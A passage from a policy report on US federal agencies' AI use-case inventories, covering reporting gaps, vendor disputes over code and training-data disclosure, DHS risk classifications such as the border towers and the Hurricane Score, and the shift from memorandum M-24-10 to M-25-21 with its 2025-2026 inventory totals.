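Agencies also left many gaps in other parts of the form. Das and colleagues counted a blank as an omission only when the entry was required to answer the question. Agencies left the question about which demographic variables the AI used blank in 57.6 percent of the 2024 entries that had to answer it. They answered the question about security approval in fewer than half of the entries that required it. Justice left the question about personal information blank in every entry that had to answer it. Such blanks seriously hinder anyone checking for discrimination, because a reader can't tell whether a model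 uses age or race, or whether the agency simply didn't fill in the form.

Documentation was often limited or missing even where agencies answered. Only 17.2 percent of the 2024 entries reported complete documentation of matters such as performance and intended use. Another 31.9 percent reported limited documentation and 16.3 percent reported none.

### Missing code and the dispute with vendors

The technology news site Gizmodo examined the 227 risky uses in the December file and reported in *Federal Agencies Lack Critical Information About Some of Their Riskiest AI Systems* that more than half came entirely from commercial vendors. Martorana had said that about 50 percent of all AI uses were developed in-house, so the government seems to have relied more on vendors for its riskiest AI than for the rest.

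| What Gizmodo counted among the 227 | Agency reported it was lacking | No answer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to source code | At least 105 | 60 |
| Documentation of training and evaluation data | At least 25 | 51 |

Customs and Border Protection and the Transportation Security Administration had no documentation on the quality of the data behind algorithms that scan travelers' bodies for threats. The Veterans Health Administration, which was acquiring a model to predict chronic disease, reported that it was "unclear how the company obtained the data" from veterans' medical records used to train the model.

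The 227 uses without source code cover very different situations. Veterans Affairs accounts for 145 of them, and a hospital would not normally expect to receive the code inside an FDA-cleared scanner. Some of the other systems were still in development or acquisition. Some early-stage uses were also exempt from these questions, so not every missing answer was a failure to report. The missing data documentation is arguably the bigger problem, though it affects fewer uses. An agency can test a model on its own cases without seeing the code, but it can't easily judge whether those tests cover the right people unless it knows whose data trained the model.

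The vendors objected to broad disclosure requirements and wanted agencies to decide case by case how much evaluation and transparency a product needs. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Gizmodo that the industry was wary of burdensome rules but accepted that government needs some transparency to trust its tools. The US Chamber of Commerce had gone further in its comments to OMB, arguing that the government should not request specific training data or datasets for the models it buys. Palantir, a major supplier of AI to the government, asked OMB not to prescribe rigid documentation and to let vendors describe risks in context.

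Vendors usually proposed giving agencies a scorecard that describes a model's data and techniques without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, a co-founder of the nonprofit AI Procurement Lab, told Gizmodo that scorecards were "only a starting point" for high-risk systems. Miller wanted contracts to establish where the data came from and whether it is representative, because an agency has the most leverage before it buys.

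Varoon Mathur, who coordinated the inventories as a senior White House adviser until January 2025, was more worried about losing public control. He accepted that working with vendors is often beneficial, but told Gizmodo that agencies frequently don't know what the vendors are doing. He argued that the government can't understand the effects of its own systems without the code, the data or the algorithm.

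Mathur's argument is strongest where an agency lacks all three. Reviewing the code alone would not necessarily have revealed problems like the racial bias that Gizmodo reported in an Internal Revenue Service tax-audit model, because bias can come from the training data or from how an agency uses the scores. Vendors therefore have a reasonable case against disclosing every product's source code. Their case for withholding information about training data is weaker, particularly for systems like the chronic disease model, where the records belonged to veterans the agency was supposed to protect.

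## Disputes over what the inventories left out, and the rules that followed

In December 2024 Hysen, the Chief AI Officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), published a detailed account of how the department had classified its AI. *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) counted 158 active uses, up from 67 uses of any kind in the 2023 inventory. Thirty-nine of the active uses affected safety or rights, and the department had deployed 29 of them. Twenty-four of the deployed uses already met the minimum practices, and OMB had granted extensions for the other five. Hysen issued no waivers, but he determined in 27 cases that a use on M-24-10's lists of AI presumed to affect safety or rights met neither definition.

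OMB's January file listed only 34 rights- or safety-impacting uses for DHS. Hysen had counted 40 two weeks before OMB posted the file. The reason for the difference is unclear, but timing may explain some of it.

### The border towers and "principal basis"

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of DHS, runs Autonomous Surveillance Towers along the border. Their sensors detect people, animals and vehicles, and AI is used to identify which objects are human. M-24-10 presumes that monitoring people's location for law enforcement is rights-impacting, but Hysen determined that the towers were not. Agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act, so in Hysen's view the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. He would have decided otherwise if the model predicted who belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out automatically. Because of strong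 public interest in the towers, Hysen told CBP to meet the minimum practices anyway, by February 1, 2025.

Writers from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, disagreed in *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, published in Just Security. They argued that the towers' purpose is to start a chain of events in which agents find and detain people. They also thought DHS was treating human review as enough to exclude a tool from the rights-impacting category, even though an output need only be an important factor to count as "a principal basis" and people tend to defer to automated outputs.

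Human review did not always keep DHS from labeling a use as rights- or safety-impacting. Fourteen of the 29 deployed uses involve face recognition or face capture, and DHS gave them that label even though a department directive already barred officers from relying on face recognition alone for enforcement.

The critics have a better case on the towers themselves. An agent can easily check whether an image shows a person, which guards well against false alarms. But without the alert, the agent may have had no reason to look at that stretch of border, so the alert seems to be at least an important factor in what the agent does next.

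DHS's labels for translation tools are also hard to reconcile. DHS classified CBP's translation app as rights- or safety-impacting, but not a similar tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was developing, partly because ICE would not use the tool alone for material vital to someone's rights. The Brennan Center writers nevertheless expected agents to use it to explain rights and deadlines.

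They preferred a rule that would treat any AI used in immigration work as affecting rights. That rule would cover a tool that warns applicants when an uploaded photo is too poor to print on a work permit card. Applicants can ignore the warning, and it does not affect the decision on their application. Requiring the full set of safeguards for this tool would probably use up reviewers' time for little benefit.

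New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) criticized DHS for first classifying 33 percent of its uses as risky and then cutting the share to 20 percent. The think tank counted 198 uses, including retired ones. The 39 labeled uses and the 27 determinations add up to 66, a third of 198, so the determinations seem to account for the whole reduction. Some reduction was to be expected because the presumed lists were only a starting point. Whether this one was too large depends on the 27 decisions, and Hysen explained only two in the post.

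### The Hurricane Score and the Risk Classification Assessment

ICE used the Hurricane Score on people it had released from detention on condition that they check in through monitoring technology. The model estimated the risk that a person would stop complying, based on factors such as past violations, time in the program and whether the person had a travel document. Officers were supposed to treat the score as one of many inputs. Hysen still classified it as rights-impacting because it informed their decisions about individuals, so the December deadline for the minimum practices applied to it.

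ICE had been using the score since February 2019, but during the review Hysen's team found that bias testing had been insufficient. The deadline prompted the team and ICE to run a test that ICE could have run years earlier, comparing scores with records of who had absconded. They found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin, and approved the tool.

However, Hysen gave no error rates with the published result, and a model can be equally inaccurate for every group. ICE also managed people with higher scores more intensively, which could have led it to detect more violations among them and made the scores look more accurate than they were. The Brennan Center writers noted that ICE listed two other risks in its inventory entry, wrongly high scores and unrepresentative training data, but gave little detail about how it dealt with them. According to Shah's *Five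 Findings from an Analysis* (2025), DHS did not plan to notify the people it scored or their lawyers. Shah directs Just Futures Law, a legal advocacy group that had been investigating the department's AI since early 2024.

The Risk Classification Assessment bears more directly on the decision to detain someone, but DHS left it out of the inventory. ICE uses it after an immigration arrest to assess whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee, based on criminal history, community ties and special vulnerabilities. It recommends certain detention decisions, but an officer makes them and a supervisor reviews them. Hysen concluded that it only automates rules ICE staff once applied on paper forms and therefore falls under M-24-10's exclusion for systems that follow human-written rules.

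Shah described the assessment as "seemingly" AI-powered but did not show that it learns from data. If Hysen's description is accurate, leaving it out was correct under the memorandum. It is still odd that a tool that recommends detention had no entry, while the Hurricane Score, which according to Hysen does not suggest decisions, had to go through the full review. The problem comes from OMB's definition of AI, and OMB kept the same exclusion in 2025.

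### Missing explanations and blank fields

The inventory gave the same statement about risks for every CBP use that affected rights or safety and had no extension. These uses made up about a third of DHS's deployed total. The statement said that CBP had tested the system and mitigated the risks, and that the details might be "law enforcement sensitive". One of these tools was CBP One, the phone app that migrants used to seek asylum appointments. Brennan Center writers pointed out that DHS had already published a privacy assessment with extensive details about the app's AI, so at least some of the information could not have been secret.

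The inventory also gave no reasons for the five extensions. Hysen's post named the tools: CBP's translation app, two programs that search social media, a body scanner for pedestrians, and a tool that crops faces from video evidence. Hysen wrote that the department needed more time to get information from vendors about training data, accuracy and monitoring, but did not specify which safeguards each tool lacked or why DHS needed to keep using it in the meantime.

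New America found that DHS had left three questions blank for 90 percent of its AI uses: whether the AI could harm people, what DHS had done about demographic disparities, and whether people could appeal. OMB required those answers only for rights- or safety-impacting uses, which made up 39 of the 198 entries, so about 80 percent could properly leave them blank. But if only about 20 uses had answers, roughly half of the 39 were missing required information.

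New America also found no use that offered a way to appeal or contest an AI-based decision. Hysen had declared 24 deployed uses compliant, so those affecting rights must have fallen under M-24-10's exceptions or had appeal procedures that DHS did not record.

Just Futures Law reported that some entries lacked contract numbers and others had numbers that matched no purchase, which made it impossible to identify the companies behind some tools. It also reported that DHS had labeled uses "retired" both when it had stopped them and when it had decided they were not AI. Shah also objected that DHS often certified its own compliance, but M-24-10 allowed an agency's own staff to do the independent evaluation.

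DHS also left out some commercial products, such as spam filters, and used a single entry for its staff's everyday use of commercial generative AI. Hysen cited OMB's reporting guidance for this but linked to the March draft. That draft excluded routine commercial products, but OMB had dropped the exclusion in August. The mistake is understandable because OMB's own inventory page linked to the same draft in December.

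There is less evidence about uses missing from the inventories entirely. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that DHS's inspector general had found 66 uses that the department initially failed to report, including ICE's facial recognition system. The inspector general published that finding in February 2025, but the audit seems to have covered 2020 to 2023, so it does not show that the December 2024 inventory omitted 66 uses. GAO had separately recommended that DHS verify its entries, and closed the recommendation after DHS wrote an expanded review process in October 2024.

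### Defense and intelligence

The Department of Defense said in a short statement in December 2024 that the Advancing American AI Act exempted it from inventory reporting. It also said it was keeping an internal inventory, had no waivers to report, and planned to verify its approach to compliance by January 10. The statement contains no counts.

The exemption does not cover the aggregate metrics that OMB's August guidance required, and it is unclear whether DoD ever published any. *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, described the publication date for such metrics as unclear. OMB's 2025 guidance omitted the requirement. DHS published no aggregate metrics, saying that its public inventory included every use M-24-10 covered, some with details removed.

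DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis was outside the inventory because it belongs to the intelligence community, whose AI falls under a separate national security memorandum from October 2024. The Brennan Center writers considered this a serious omission because the office works on domestic threats and, they wrote, had developed AI tools that could analyze Americans' social media posts.

### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

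President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but M-24-10 stayed in force until April 3, when OMB's new director replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memorandum kept the annual inventories, the Chief AI Officers and a set of minimum practices. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

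Brookings described this as a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is "the principal basis" for them, but M-24-10 had also used "a principal basis" in its definitions and applied the looser test only to its presumed lists. The new list, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency can argue that a tool in a listed field was never presumed to be high-impact.

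Vought added that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which partly answers the Brennan Center's complaint. But a footnote excludes AI used in a listed field if its output isn't a principal basis for the decision. DHS could make the same argument about its towers under either memorandum.

The new rules also gave agencies more freedom in several other ways:

- An agency official can make a determination by documenting it and notifying the Chief AI Officer, who sends it to OMB only on request. M-24-10 had reserved these decisions for the Chief AI Officer, with a report to OMB each time.
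- Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though agencies should still apply the practices where practicable.
- Agencies no longer have to offer an opt-out from AI in regular operation, or tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them.
- Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply, four months after the last of the 2024 extensions would have expired.

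Agencies still have to publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with the reasons. Vought promised detailed instructions for these summaries, but OMB's 2025 reporting guidance covered only the waiver summaries.

### The 2025 questions

OMB sent agencies its first version of the 2025 guidance on June 27, 2025 without publishing it, according to FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved the deadline for public inventories from December 2 to January 28, 2026. The final form has 32 fields, down from 47.

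| 2024 question | 2025 form |
|---|---|
| Impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, appeals | Kept |
| Personal information, demographic variables in the model | Kept |
| Rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither | Merged into one question about high-impact status |
| Four dates in the life of the system | Merged into one start date |
| Contract number | Replaced with the vendor's name |
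| Agency's access to the code, documentation of training data | Dropped |
| Notice to the public, opt-out, steps against demographic disparities | Dropped |
| Whether the AI can act without human involvement | Dropped |
| None on operator training or fail-safes | Added |

Naming the vendor helps readers who had struggled with missing contract numbers. But without the questions on code and documentation, nobody can use the 2025 inventory to repeat Gizmodo's count of risky systems that agencies could not inspect. OMB also limited the questions about safeguards to fully deployed high-impact uses, so agencies no longer have to answer them for tools in pilots or development. The inventory also no longer requires agencies to give a reason for withholding a use from the public.

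OMB listed 20 purposes for routine commercial AI, such as sorting email and drafting documents. Agencies could report these once for the whole organization unless a use was high-impact. DHS had done much the same a year earlier under the wrong version of the guidance.

### The 2025 totals

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Fifty-six agencies made submissions. Brookings counted 41 agencies with uses to list, so the other 15 presumably reported none.

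This is a 69 percent increase over the final 2024 total of 2,133. Government Executive reported a 105 percent increase because it measured from the 1,757 uses in OMB's incomplete December 2024 file. Even the 69 percent figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and its spokesperson told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had started reporting research projects and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the increase is about 51 percent.

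The share of uses labeled risky fell from 16 percent in 2024 to 12 percent in 2025. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those labeled risky in 2024 were still high-impact in 2025. Agencies had downgraded another 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Most labels therefore stayed the same after the rules changed, and part of the drop in the share comes from the hundreds of low-risk entries that NASA added.

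Agencies across the government put 110 uses in a new category, "presumed high-impact but determined not". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. Friedler thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover the border towers and ICE's translation tool but not the photo checker.

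Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies first published these inventories before the April 3 compliance deadline, so some gaps may have reflected unfinished work.

### Homeland Security in 2026

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that DHS's January 2026 inventory had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that DHS had presumed were high-impact but determined were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces standardized addresses. DHS labeled Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, as high-impact. ICE had been using the app since May 2025 without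 a completed impact assessment, a fail-safe or an appeal process.

DHS published its updated inventory in July, three months after the deadline to meet the minimum practices or stop using the tools. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had generally filled in the missing safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, asked what had been happening with those tools between April and July.

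Some of the other changes removed information. CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without giving a reason and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE reclassified a license plate reader as a pilot, which could exempt it from the minimum practices, although it had been in use since September 2025. DHS also disclosed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation service since June 2025, though the January inventory listed it as not yet deployed. This is apparently the tool that DHS decided in 2024 did not affect rights.

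ICE had also retired the Hurricane Score. The department gave FedScoop no explanation, so it is unclear whether the safeguards were a factor. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had labeled high-impact. In August the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is likely not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That conflicts with M-25-21, which lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

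### The Small Business Administration and the 2026 inventories

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. In September its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) described a dispute over a pilot that the agency had left out of the inventory. The pilot looks for fraud in pandemic loans under a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with Palantir in January.

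The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to detect fraudulent use of government services is high-impact, so the managers would have to show that the flags aren't a principal basis for any action against borrowers. Either way, the pilot belonged in the inventory, because OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices but not from reporting. The agency agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for collecting every AI use and updating the inventory at least once a year.

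OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventories by early December 2026. Agencies may already have them, since OMB circulated the 2025 guidance privately at first.
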